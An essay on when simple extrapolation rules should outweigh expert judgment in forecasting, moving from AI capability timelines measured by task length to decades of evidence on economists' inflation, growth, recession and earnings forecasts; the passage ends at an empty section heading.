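# When reference-class extrapolation should overrule expert judgment on AI timelines

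## Kinds of forecast and how they are scored

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters can ask experts or extend a record of past progress by a fixed rule. These two methods often give different dates, so anyone planning around a date must decide how much weight to give each.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by task length, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR calls this the "time horizon". As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The task length is the human time at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A task length of 8 hours describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may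 finish them much faster.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel when a model would reach 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach that level in 2030 or earlier, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier, mostly short-range forecasting tournaments.

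The best task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, about 2.4 doublings short of 8 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days on data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those figures are for 50% success, but METR finds the 80% trend very similar. Extrapolating from the survey's opening day, these doubling times give 8 hours in August 2027, March 2027 and November 2026 respectively. The date also depends on the starting point. On 8 May METR added a model with an 80% task length of 3 hours 6 minutes, and from there even the slowest doubling time gives the end of January 2027.

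Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Drawing on that update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that task length still doubles about every 3.6 months, which is between the two faster rates above. So on this question the extrapolation looks better than the expert median. But one question about one fast-moving quantity isn't enough to decide how much weight experts deserve in general. That requires many forecasts by both methods about the same things, and a way to score them.

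### Experts, and rules that use only past data

Expert judgment means a forecast that people make from subject knowledge, whatever tools they also consult, including trend lines. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted what the 50% task length would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra's median guess was 24 because recent growth might have been faster (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March a new model had been measured at about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra had raised the December guess to over 100. Both forecasts are expert judgment, although the January one was only a few hours above the trend. Comparing such experts with the trend mostly tests whether their adjustments to it help.

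An outside-view model is any fixed rule that forecasts from past data alone. To use one, a forecaster first picks a reference class, the set of past cases that the new case is thought to belong to. The base rate is how often an event happened in that class, or the average value of a quantity in it. Picking the class takes judgment, and people disagree about which class is right for some targets, including artificial general intelligence (AGI).

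The simplest rule is the no-change forecast. *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010) compares professional economists' forecasts with two versions of it, the most recent inflation rate and the median of the 20 most recent rates. The latest value is the best available forecast when the series is a random walk, meaning that each period adds an unpredictable step to the previous value. The median of recent values is best when the series is white noise, meaning independent draws around a fixed level, because the latest value is then no more informative about the future than any other.

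A historical average forecast is the mean of all past values. Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* places it at one end of a range and the latest-value forecast at the other, with averages over a recent window in between. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is how often the event has happened. If a certain kind of crisis broke out in 3 of the past 60 years, the forecast for next year is 5%. Trend extrapolation assumes that a quantity will keep growing or falling at its past rate.

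These rules can give very different results. Suppose yearly sales of a machine, in thousands, were 4, 6, 5, 9, 12 and 18 over the past six years, and someone wants a forecast for year 9, three years ahead.

| Rule | Working | Forecast for year 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 54 ÷ 6 | 9 |
| No change, median of last three years | middle of 9, 12, 18 | 12 |
| No change, latest value | 18 | 18 |
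| Trend, straight line from first to last value | 18 + 3 × 2.8 | 26 |
| Trend, constant percentage growth | 18 × 1.35³ | 44 |

An event-frequency forecast uses the same series to estimate the probability of an event. Sales fell in one of the five year-to-year changes, so the estimated chance of a fall from year 8 to year 9 is 20%.

An industry expert who forecasts 25 would be close to the straight line, 16 above the average and 19 below the percentage trend. The rules' own forecasts span a range of 35. The claim that the outside view beats the experts is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which rule they mean, and they need to do so before the outcome is known, because one of the five rules will usually land near the truth by luck. In *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of their forecasting textbook, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos treat such rules mainly as benchmarks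 for more sophisticated methods, though they acknowledge that sometimes no such method does better.

### Measuring error

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2026 about 2030 has a horizon of four years. Conventions differ a little. In the US survey that Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir study, a forecast for the current quarter counts as one quarter ahead, so "five quarters" means a forecast issued a year before the quarter it is about.

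The usual measure for forecasts of quantities is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction. If an economist forecasts inflation of 2, 3 and 4% for three years and the outcomes are 3, 3 and 2%, the misses are 1, 0 and 2 points and the mean absolute error is 1 point. Some studies average the squared misses instead, which gives large misses more weight.

Probability forecasts need a different measure. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the Brier score for weather forecasts, and it is now used for almost any yes-or-no forecast. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives 0.92 to an event that happens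 and 0.34 to one that doesn't, the squared differences are 0.0064 and 0.1156, and the Brier score is their average, 0.061. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% scores about 0.02 without knowing anything about individual cases. An expert who scores 0.03 on those questions has done worse than that forecaster. On questions where half the events happen, always saying 50% scores 0.25, so an expert who scores 0.15 has done well.

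The skill score deals with this by dividing out the benchmark:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{expert error}}{\text{benchmark error}}$$

Suppose two of ten possible events happen. A forecaster who gives every event the base rate of 20% has a Brier score of 0.16. An expert who gives 40% to the two that happen and 15% to the other eight has a score of 0.09. The expert's skill relative to the base-rate benchmark is 1 − 0.09/0.16, or 0.44. Zero would mean a tie with the benchmark, and a negative number would mean that the expert did worse. The same formula works with mean absolute error. The expert edge is a named outside-view model's error minus the experts' error on the same questions, and the formula gives that edge as a share of the model's error.

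Fair scoring also requires the rule to use only data that existed on the forecast date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, checks METR's trend this way. It fits the trend line only to models released before a cut-off date, then compares the line's predictions with the results of models measured later.

### Why an expert edge might fade

An unemployment rate fluctuates around a roughly fixed average. If it tends to close a fifth of its gap to that average each period, while random shocks also move it, its persistence is 0.8, the share of the gap that remains after one period. When unemployment is 5 points above its average today, the best forecast is 4 points above after one period, 1.6 after five and 0.5 after ten. In general, the expected gap after $h$ periods is today's gap times $0.8^h$.

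The table shows how much an expert with no other advantage gains from knowing exactly where the quantity stands today and how quickly it returns to its average. It sets the mean absolute error of the historical average to 1, and assumes that the average is known and that the shocks follow a bell curve. The expert's error is then $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^{2h}}$, and the error of a forecast that simply repeats the latest value is $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.8^h)}$.

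| Periods ahead | Share of today's gap left | Expert's error | Latest-value error | Skill against historical average | Skill against latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1.34 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The expert's edge over the historical average nearly disappears after five periods. This is the main theoretical reason to expect experts' advantage to shrink at long range, because much of what they know concerns the present, which matters less the further ahead they forecast. But the same expert's edge over the latest-value forecast grows, because repeating today's value becomes less accurate as the series drifts back towards its average. So a finding that experts keep their lead at long range may only mean that they were compared with a poor benchmark.

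The argument applies imperfectly to AI. Task length has no fixed average to return to, and the trend extrapolations diverge as the horizon lengthens. Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's slowest and fastest doubling times give about 5 and 26 hours after one year. After three years they give about 72 and 7,600 hours, and the higher figure is nearly four years of full-time work. An expert could therefore seem much more accurate than one of these extrapolations and much less accurate than the other.

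### Why an edge might last

An expert may know of a cause that will change the process being forecast, such as a law about to take effect, a factory under construction, or a shortage of some input. Forecasters call a lasting change of this kind a structural break, and fixed rules can't anticipate one because past data contain no trace of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, makes a similar point about AI when it calls for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

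In the unemployment example, suppose the average is about to shift by one standard deviation (a typical-sized departure from the old average) and the expert foresees the whole shift. The expert's skill against the historical average ten periods ahead is then 0.32, up from 0.01. If the expert predicts the shift and it never comes, the skill is −0.46. An expert who forecasts the full shift in such cases has to be right about half the time to do as well as the historical average. Knowing about causes therefore helps at long range only if experts can tell real shifts from imagined ones, and how often they can is an empirical question.

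Recent US inflation offers a small, mixed test at a one-year horizon. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) uses surveys from 2021 to 2023 to compare professional forecasters with a neural network that estimates the underlying trend of inflation. The network was much more accurate while inflation was rising, and the professionals better anticipated the fall. Perhaps they understood something that past inflation did not yet reflect, such as the likely effect of higher interest rates. But they had missed the rise, and twelve quarterly surveys covering one surge are limited evidence.

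### Falling accuracy and a falling edge

For most things people forecast, everyone's accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. This doesn't imply that experts lose their lead over simple rules, though people often confuse the two claims.

If experts in one field have a mean absolute error of 1 at one year and 3 at ten years, while a no-change forecast has errors of 2 and 6, the experts' error triples but their skill stays at 0.5. Their absolute lead over the no-change forecast grows from 1 to 3. If experts in another field have errors of 1 and 2, while the historical average has an error of 2 at both horizons, their skill falls from 0.5 to zero, even though their ten-year forecasts are more accurate than those in the first field.

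How much weight experts should get depends on how large their errors are relative to the extrapolation rule's, and on how much the two tend to miss in the same direction. A list of embarrassing long-range predictions by AI researchers doesn't support extrapolation unless someone also works out what extrapolation would have predicted on the same dates. Nobody can make this comparison for AGI yet. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against, so the evidence on long horizons has to come largely from subjects where the outcomes are known.

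## US inflation and output up to five quarters ahead

Economists have published numerical forecasts at fixed horizons for more than half a century, and anyone can calculate what a simple rule would have predicted on the same dates. The oldest quarterly record in the United States is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research ran the survey from 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over in 1990, according to the bank's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page.

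The panelists are private-sector economists and university professors. One round that DS News covered had 45 panelists. The bank publishes each person's forecasts under an anonymous ID number. Every quarter they forecast output, unemployment, interest rates and several other quantities, including, since 1981, inflation in the consumer price index (CPI). They give figures for the current quarter and the next four, and annual figures for the current and following years. A few questions cover much longer periods, including one on productivity growth over ten years.

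Panelists reply around the middle of the quarter. By then they have seen the first official estimate of the previous quarter's output and the current quarter's first monthly figures for unemployment and interest rates (Stark 2010, *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*). They usually haven't seen that month's consumer price figures. Most studies of the survey treat the median reply as the panel's forecast.

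### Inflation, quarter by quarter

Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir scored the panel's CPI forecasts for the 59 quarters from mid-1995 to early 2010 against their two no-change rules. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points of annualised quarterly inflation. The last two rows show these errors as skill scores.

| | Current quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF median | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
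| Median of the last 20 rates | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Latest value carried forward | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| Panel's skill against the 20-rate median | 0.39 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Panel's skill against the latest value | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

For the current quarter, the economists were far more accurate than either rule. Their lead over the 20-rate median disappeared by the next quarter. Their lead over the latest value roughly halved and then held steady, and it was statistically significant at every horizon except the third quarter. Someone using the customary benchmark, the latest value, would therefore have concluded that expertise improves forecasts for at least a year.

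The fourth quarter of 2008 helps explain the pattern. When the panelists replied, the latest known inflation rate was close to 7%. They expected a rate below −3% for the quarter already under way and about 2% a year later. Inflation that quarter was −9.2%, so the panel missed by about 6 points and the latest-value rule by about 16. Halfway through a quarter, an economist can already see a collapse in energy prices, but a quarter earlier there may be no sign of it. In February 2026 the panel expected 2.7% inflation for the second quarter. By May it expected 6%, because energy prices had surged after the US and Israel attacked Iran in late February, as Briefs reported in *Top Forecasters Just More Than Doubled Their Inflation Forecast* (2026).

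The best rule changed over time. In the calm years up to 2000, the latest value had the smallest errors at the third and fourth quarters (0.78 and 0.88, against 0.93 and 0.95 for the panel). From 2001 to 2005, the 20-rate median was more accurate than the panel at every horizon beyond the current quarter. From 2006, it was about as accurate as the panel, while the latest value's errors were more than a point larger. So choosing between the two rules often mattered more than choosing between the panel and the better rule, and a forecaster in 1995 could not have been sure which rule to pick. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir got similar results with windows other than 20 quarters, so the length of the window mattered little.

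They also compared two measures of uncertainty, the spread of the panelists' forecasts and the spread of the last 20 rates. They used a score that extends the absolute error to a whole probability distribution, where lower is better. Five quarters ahead, the panel scored 1.27 and past rates scored 1.11, and too many outcomes fell outside the panel's entire range. This isn't quite a failure by the panelists, who had never offered their disagreement as a forecast of uncertainty. But anyone who treats the range of expert opinion as the range of plausible outcomes will be overconfident.

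### Why other studies favour the surveys

Several well-known studies find that surveys are more accurate than statistical models. Clements (2010), in *Why are survey forecasts superior to model forecasts?*, cites Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), who found that surveys predicted annual inflation a year ahead better than models based on past inflation, the real economy or bond yields. Faust and Wright reached a similar conclusion in a 2013 handbook chapter, and added that a smooth path from the survey's current-quarter forecast to its long-run forecast did about as well as the full survey forecast.

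Clements and Stark both compare the SPF panel with autoregressions, which forecast a quantity from its own recent values and, at longer horizons, usually predict a return to its average. The table divides the panel's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) by the autoregression's, so a figure below 1 means the panel was more accurate. The Clements figures are square roots of the published ratios, which puts both studies on the same scale.

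| Inflation measure and rule | Current quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI, autoregression (Clements) | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| GDP prices, autoregression (Clements) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| GDP prices, autoregression (Stark) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| GDP prices, latest value (Stark) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.94 |

Clements, like Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, finds that the panel has a large lead on CPI inflation in the current quarter and none by the fifth. They differ mainly about the second quarter, where Clements still finds the panel's error 15% smaller.

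Much of that gap probably comes from the sample period. Clements starts in 1981, when inflation was falling from very high levels. Over the following decades, the panel's year-ahead forecast fell from around 8% to around 2%, while the average forecast from the autoregression, which used data back to 1947, hardly moved. This was a structural break, and the economists' forecasts adjusted to it better than the model's. Most of the fall was over by 1995, when Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's comparison begins. Their 20-rate median also discards data after five years.

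The two studies reach opposite results even for the same panel's forecasts of GDP prices. Five quarters ahead, the panel's error was 5% larger than the autoregression's in Clements's test and 17% smaller in Stark's. This reversal seems more likely to come from the data used to fit the autoregression than from the slightly different years the studies cover. Stark fits it to the most recent 15 years, so in 1985 it reflected the inflation of the 1970s and would have tended to forecast too high. Clements uses a longer history that also includes the low inflation of the 1950s and early 1960s.

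Inflation over the coming year is easier for the panel to forecast than inflation in the fifth quarter alone, because the year includes the nearest quarters, where the panel does best, and averaging over four quarters removes some of the unpredictable noise. The survey lead that Ang, Bekaert and Wei found for annual inflation is therefore compatible with a tie on the fifth quarter.

Clements also tested how long the panelists' knowledge of temporary movements stays useful. Where a median forecast overshot the panel's year-ahead forecast, Clements used the year-ahead forecast instead. For CPI inflation, this raised the average squared error by 45% in the current quarter and 10% in the next, but made the forecasts very slightly more accurate from the third quarter on. The economists' detailed view of the near future therefore improved the forecasts for about two quarters, after which their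 guess at where inflation would settle was just as good.

### Inflation since 2010

In the 2010s, a constant inflation forecast could be as accurate as experts' forecasts. The Dallas Fed (2015) found that fixed forecasts of 2.3% for CPI inflation and 2% for inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index did better than professional forecasters on the headline measures. These fixed forecasts weren't purely outside-view, though, because the Federal Reserve had announced a 2% target in 2012, and trusting it to hit the target took some judgment.

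Then inflation surged. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) tracks the SPF's forecasts of core PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy. The mean absolute error of one-year-ahead forecasts was 0.34 percentage points before the pandemic and 1.54 for those made from mid-2020 to the end of 2023.

Some rules would have done better than the panel, but not reliably. In late 2021 the panel forecast 2.3% inflation for 2022, 2.4 points below the actual 4.7%. Carrying forward the 2021 rate of 4.5% would have missed by only 0.2 points, but that figure came out after the panel had replied. The 20-rate median, which had matched the economists up to 2010, would have done worst of the three, missing by at least 2.7 points, because core inflation had stayed between roughly 1% and 2% for the decade before 2021.

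Neither rule would have predicted the start of the surge. In December 2020, with inflation still below 2%, Federal Reserve policymakers expected 1.8% for 2021, but it reached 4.5%. Carrying forward the latest value would also have predicted the decline poorly. It would have put 2023 inflation at 4.5%, 1.4 points above the actual 3.1%, while the policymakers' December 2021 forecast missed by 0.8 points.

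The experts' forecasts did have one systematic weakness. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) finds that policymakers' forecasts for a given year typically start near 2% and then move too little. When policymakers had already raised a forecast, they usually needed to raise it further. Private forecasters probably did the same, since the Chicago Fed shows their forecasts moving closely with the policymakers'. Households' inflation forecasts were much less accurate than the professionals' before 2020, but more accurate from then until about mid-2023.

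The European Central Bank runs a similar survey with longer horizons. Profumo (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area*, compared forecasts from 35 quarterly rounds between 2002 and 2010 with two autoregressions and a forecast that repeats the latest value, at one, two and five years ahead. The economists had no statistically clear lead on inflation at any horizon. For unemployment five years ahead, repeating the latest value gave significantly smaller squared errors than the economists' forecasts. In rounds from 2008 to 2012 the economists led more often, notably over the latest value for inflation two years ahead, but they were still behind on five-year unemployment. With so few rounds, the tests could easily have missed a real difference, so the inflation result doesn't show that the economists and the benchmarks were equally accurate.

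Forecasts in later rounds of the European survey lost accuracy quickly beyond the current year. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, report mean absolute errors on inflation of 0.19 points for the current year, 1.00 for the next year and 1.03 for the year after, in rounds from 2013 to 2023. They didn't score a simple rule, but they gave the same task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and its errors were 0.20, 0.95 and 1.02. Its training data covered most of those years, so it may have memorized some of the answers.

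### Output, unemployment and interest rates

Stark's comparison for 1985 to 2007 covers other quantities too. The figures are again the panel's root-mean-square error as a share of the rule's.

| Quantity and rule | Current quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, latest value | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Output growth, autoregression | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
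| Unemployment, latest value | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Unemployment, autoregression with monthly data | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 10-year Treasury yield, latest value | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The results for output growth are much like those for CPI inflation. The panel's error rises from 1.40 points in the current quarter to 1.78 in the fifth. The panel remains more accurate than a forecast that repeats the latest value, because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that the last figure is a poor guide. Its advantage over the autoregression is almost gone by the third quarter. Clements finds nearly the same decline over a slightly longer period, with the ratio of the panel's error to the autoregression's rising from 0.82 to 0.96. Even the current-quarter advantage depends on which official figures are used to measure the errors. The panel's error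 is 19% smaller than the autoregression's against the first published estimates, but only 9% smaller against the revised data of 2010. Profumo also cites three studies, two of them with data into the 2010s, that found little or no advantage for the US panel over simple benchmarks after the mid-1980s.

Unemployment is the clearest exception. In the fifth quarter, the panel's error was still 21% smaller than the autoregression's, even when Stark gave the autoregression the same monthly unemployment figures the panelists had seen. Unemployment moves slowly, so what an economist knows about the labour market today probably stays relevant for longer. Treasury bond yields also move slowly, but after two quarters the panel's forecasts of them were no better than using the latest value. Bond prices already reflect what traders expect, so forecasters have little to add.

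### Recessions

Average errors could hide how forecasts perform in the cases people care about most, such as recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It uses the average private-sector forecast of annual growth and counts any year of falling output as a recession. The sample has 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%.

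| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, of 153 | False alarms | Wrong calls in total | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 156 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 157 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 96 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 68 | 0.4 |

A rule that never predicts a recession would have been wrong 153 times. The economists did slightly worse than this rule until the recession year began, but much better by April of that year. The International Monetary Fund's forecasters had almost the same record as the economists, missing 147 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before.

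However, this is poor evidence for extrapolation, because average past growth is positive in nearly every country, so a historical average would also have missed practically all the recessions. Carrying forward the latest growth rate would have missed every recession that followed a year of growth.

The economists also had some relevant information. When their average forecast in April predicted a recession for the following year, one occurred in 5 of 13 cases, or 38%, about three times the base rate. Around the middle of the year before a recession, their forecasts for the affected countries began to fall below the usual level, but not nearly far enough. An and colleagues consider whether forecasters avoid predicting recessions because a false alarm would hurt them more than a correct warning would help them. But forecasters were also slow to recognise booms, where that fear should matter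 less. An and colleagues take this as some support for the view that forecasters mainly lack information.

Counting right and wrong calls is also unfair to the economists, because someone who forecasts 1% growth can still see a substantial chance of recession. A fairer test would compare the Brier score of their stated recession probabilities with that of a constant 12% forecast.

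## Growth and inflation in 89 countries up to ten years ahead

Most of the US survey's questions cover at most five quarters ahead. Consensus Economics, a firm that polls forecasters at banks, consultancies and other companies, asks about years much further ahead. Its long-term survey goes back to 1989 for the G7 countries and now covers 89 countries. Respondents in April 2025, for example, would give a growth figure for each year from 2025 to 2030 and an average for 2031 to 2035.

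Halperin and Mazlish (2025) used this survey in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* to study how experts' errors change with the horizon. They looked at inflation and growth in GDP, consumption and investment, with about 4,200 forecast rounds each for GDP and inflation and about 3,200 each for consumption and investment. They took the outcomes from the World Bank and left out 2020 and later years because of the pandemic. Consensus Economics gave them only the average forecast and its spread, so their results describe the panel as a whole.

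### How the errors change with the horizon

Halperin and Mazlish asked whether anything the forecasters already knew could have predicted their errors. They tested two candidates, the latest revision to the forecast and the level of the previous forecast:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{forecast} = a + b_1 \times \text{latest revision} + b_2 \times \text{previous forecast}$$

They measured everything in standard deviations from what was usual for each country, quantity and horizon. Otherwise, the enormous errors on Venezuelan inflation would have outweighed the small ones on Swiss inflation. If forecasters used their information well, both coefficients would be zero.

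| Years ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest revision ($b_1$) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Previous forecast ($b_2$) | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.44 |
| Cut in squared error from correcting for both | 2.1% | 11.0% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% | 22.4% |

The first coefficient shows whether forecasters revise their forecasts by the right amount. When they raise a current-year forecast by one standard deviation, the outcome tends to be 0.16 standard deviations above the new forecast, so they should have raised it further. When they raise a forecast for six to ten years ahead by one standard deviation, the outcome tends to be 0.21 standard deviations below the new forecast, so they raised it too much.

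The second coefficient shows whether unusual forecasts are too extreme. If the forecast for six to ten years ahead was one standard deviation above its usual level and forecasters don't revise it, the outcome tends to fall short of it by 0.44 standard deviations. Unusually low forecasts likewise tend to be too low.

The current-year result fits the finding that Federal Reserve policymakers move their inflation forecasts too little. One year ahead, the revision coefficient is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03, so the true value could easily be zero. At horizons of two years or more, forecasters overreact by both measures, most strongly at the longest horizon.

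This pattern appears for all four quantities, in advanced and emerging economies, and in both halves of the sample. It also holds when Halperin and Mazlish drop every forecast made before 2008 about 2008 or later, which removes three quarters of the observations at six to ten years. But the 3,221 observations at that horizon overlap heavily and are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The earliest possible forecast covers 1995 to 1999, so outcomes up to 2019 make only five separate five-year periods, and many countries had booms and slumps at the same time.

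### What the correction can and can't show

The last row of the table comes from an out-of-sample test. At each survey date, Halperin and Mazlish estimated the two coefficients from earlier surveys and used them to adjust the new forecasts. At long range, the adjustment is a form of shrinkage that moves an unusually high or low forecast part of the way back towards its usual level. It made almost no difference for the current year, but at six to ten years it cut the squared error by 22.4% and the root-mean-square error by about 12%.

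Halperin and Mazlish may overstate the long-range gain. They write that the correction uses only information available at the time, but nobody knows how a forecast for six to ten years ahead turned out until a decade later. They don't explain whether they excluded forecasts whose outcomes weren't yet known at the time from the estimates.

The correction starts from the experts' forecast and pulls it towards the survey's own past level, so the test also doesn't compare the experts with an outside-view model, such as a historical average or a no-change forecast of growth. The economists might have beaten both of those rules comfortably and still have gained 22% from the adjustment.

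Measuring each series against its own past also leaves out one large error, constant optimism, because it sets the average forecast error to zero. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) uses the same survey for 38 countries that produce about 90% of world output. Over 2008 to 2018, the long-range forecasts overestimated global growth by 1.2 percentage points on average, and the three-year forecasts by 0.7. The period includes the 2008–09 recession and a weak recovery, so much of the gap may reflect a single unforeseen event.

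### Why long-range forecasts overreact

One explanation is that people change their view of where a quantity will eventually settle too readily when new data arrive. *Overreaction and Working Memory* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) reports a large randomized experiment in which people forecast numbers from stable random processes. The participants gave too much weight to the most recent number, especially when forecasting further ahead. Halperin and Mazlish think their own results fit this explanation.

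*Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence* (Flynn, Meinert and Sastry, 2026) shows that forecasters who reason correctly could also produce the pattern if they are unsure how persistent a quantity is. Suppose 0.8 of any gap from the average remains after each period, as in the earlier unemployment example, but a forecaster thinks 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely. The forecaster correctly expects 0.8 of the gap to remain after one period. After ten periods, 0.03 would remain at the lower persistence and 0.35 at the higher, so the forecaster expects 0.19, while the true figure is 0.11. The ten-period forecast therefore responds about 75% too strongly to today's news, even though the forecaster's view of persistence is correct on average.

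Random noise can also look like overreaction, because a long-range forecast that is too high by chance will tend to appear as an upward revision followed by an outcome below the forecast. Halperin and Mazlish reply that forecasters disagree no more about distant years than about near ones, and that squared errors are not noticeably larger at six to ten years than for the current year. This only partly answers the objection, because the longest forecast is for a five-year average, and averaging would reduce both the disagreement and the errors even if the forecasts for single years were noisier.

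The noise explanation comes from research on company earnings. That research also compares experts directly with simple rules at several horizons, a comparison missing from the Consensus data. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021) compares stock analysts' median forecasts of US companies' earnings per share with a no-change forecast and several statistical models. The models used company accounts and share data from the previous five years. The table gives mean squared error as a percentage of the average squared earnings figure. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

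| Forecast | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 11.0 | 36.7 | 42.4 |
| No change | 20.1 | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| Random forest | 15.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Random forest that also uses the analysts' forecasts | 10.0 | 24.2 | 24.3 |

The analysts' squared error was 45% smaller than that of the no-change forecast at one year, but 5% larger at two years and 21% larger at three. Every machine-learning model that de Silva and Thesmar tried beat the analysts at two and three years, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best model afterwards. Adding the analysts' forecasts to the random forest still cut its error by 36% at one year, 8% at two and 3% at three.

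This is a clear case of experts' advantage fading and then reversing within three years. De Silva and Thesmar attribute the reversal to bias and noise, both of which grow quickly with the horizon. They suggest analysts may have weaker incentives to forecast distant years accurately, which might not be true of forecasters in other fields. The three-year sample is also less than a quarter the size of the one-year sample, so the companies in the two columns may differ.

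A fourth account starts from the fact that nobody can observe a long-run trend directly. In *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) studied individual forecasts of 16 US quantities from 1998 to 2016, with horizons of up to six to eleven years. In their model, each quantity is the sum of a slow-moving trend, a temporary cycle and some noise. When new data surprise forecasters, they attribute part of the surprise to the trend and part to the cycle, so their long-range forecasts move along with their short-range ones. Consistent with the model, the individual forecasters often revise their long-range views, and those revisions follow changes in their short-range forecasts of output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates.

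Learning of this kind explains why long-range forecasts move at all. They would move too much only if forecasters overestimated how much the trend changes. Correcting long-range revisions by pulling them back should help if they are mostly noise or overreaction, but does harm if the trend really is shifting. During the long fall in US inflation after 1981, for example, a rule that pulled the economists' forecasts back towards their earlier level would have made them worse.

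### Overconfidence beyond a year

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its panelists for probabilities as well as single figures. A panelist might give a 40% chance that inflation will be between 2.5% and 2.9%. These probabilities are a fairer test of how well experts anticipate their own errors than the spread between panelists discussed earlier, because each panelist states their own uncertainty.

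Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a New York Fed article, compares those stated uncertainties with the actual errors for output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. It divides the squared error by the variance implied by the forecaster's probabilities. A ratio of 1 means forecasters judged their accuracy correctly on average. The ratio was below 1 for horizons under a year, so forecasters were somewhat more accurate than they thought. It was between 2 and 4 for horizons of one to two years, and the square root of that ratio implies errors roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as forecasters expected.

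The evidence is firmer for output growth than for inflation. The ratio for output growth was clearly above 1 only at horizons longer than six quarters, while the 90% error bands for inflation included 1 at every horizon. The switch from underconfidence to overconfidence also appeared when the researchers excluded the pandemic, although the amount of overconfidence varied with the period. This switch happens at about the same horizon as the switch from underreaction to overreaction in the Consensus data.

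### How quickly national growth returns to the average

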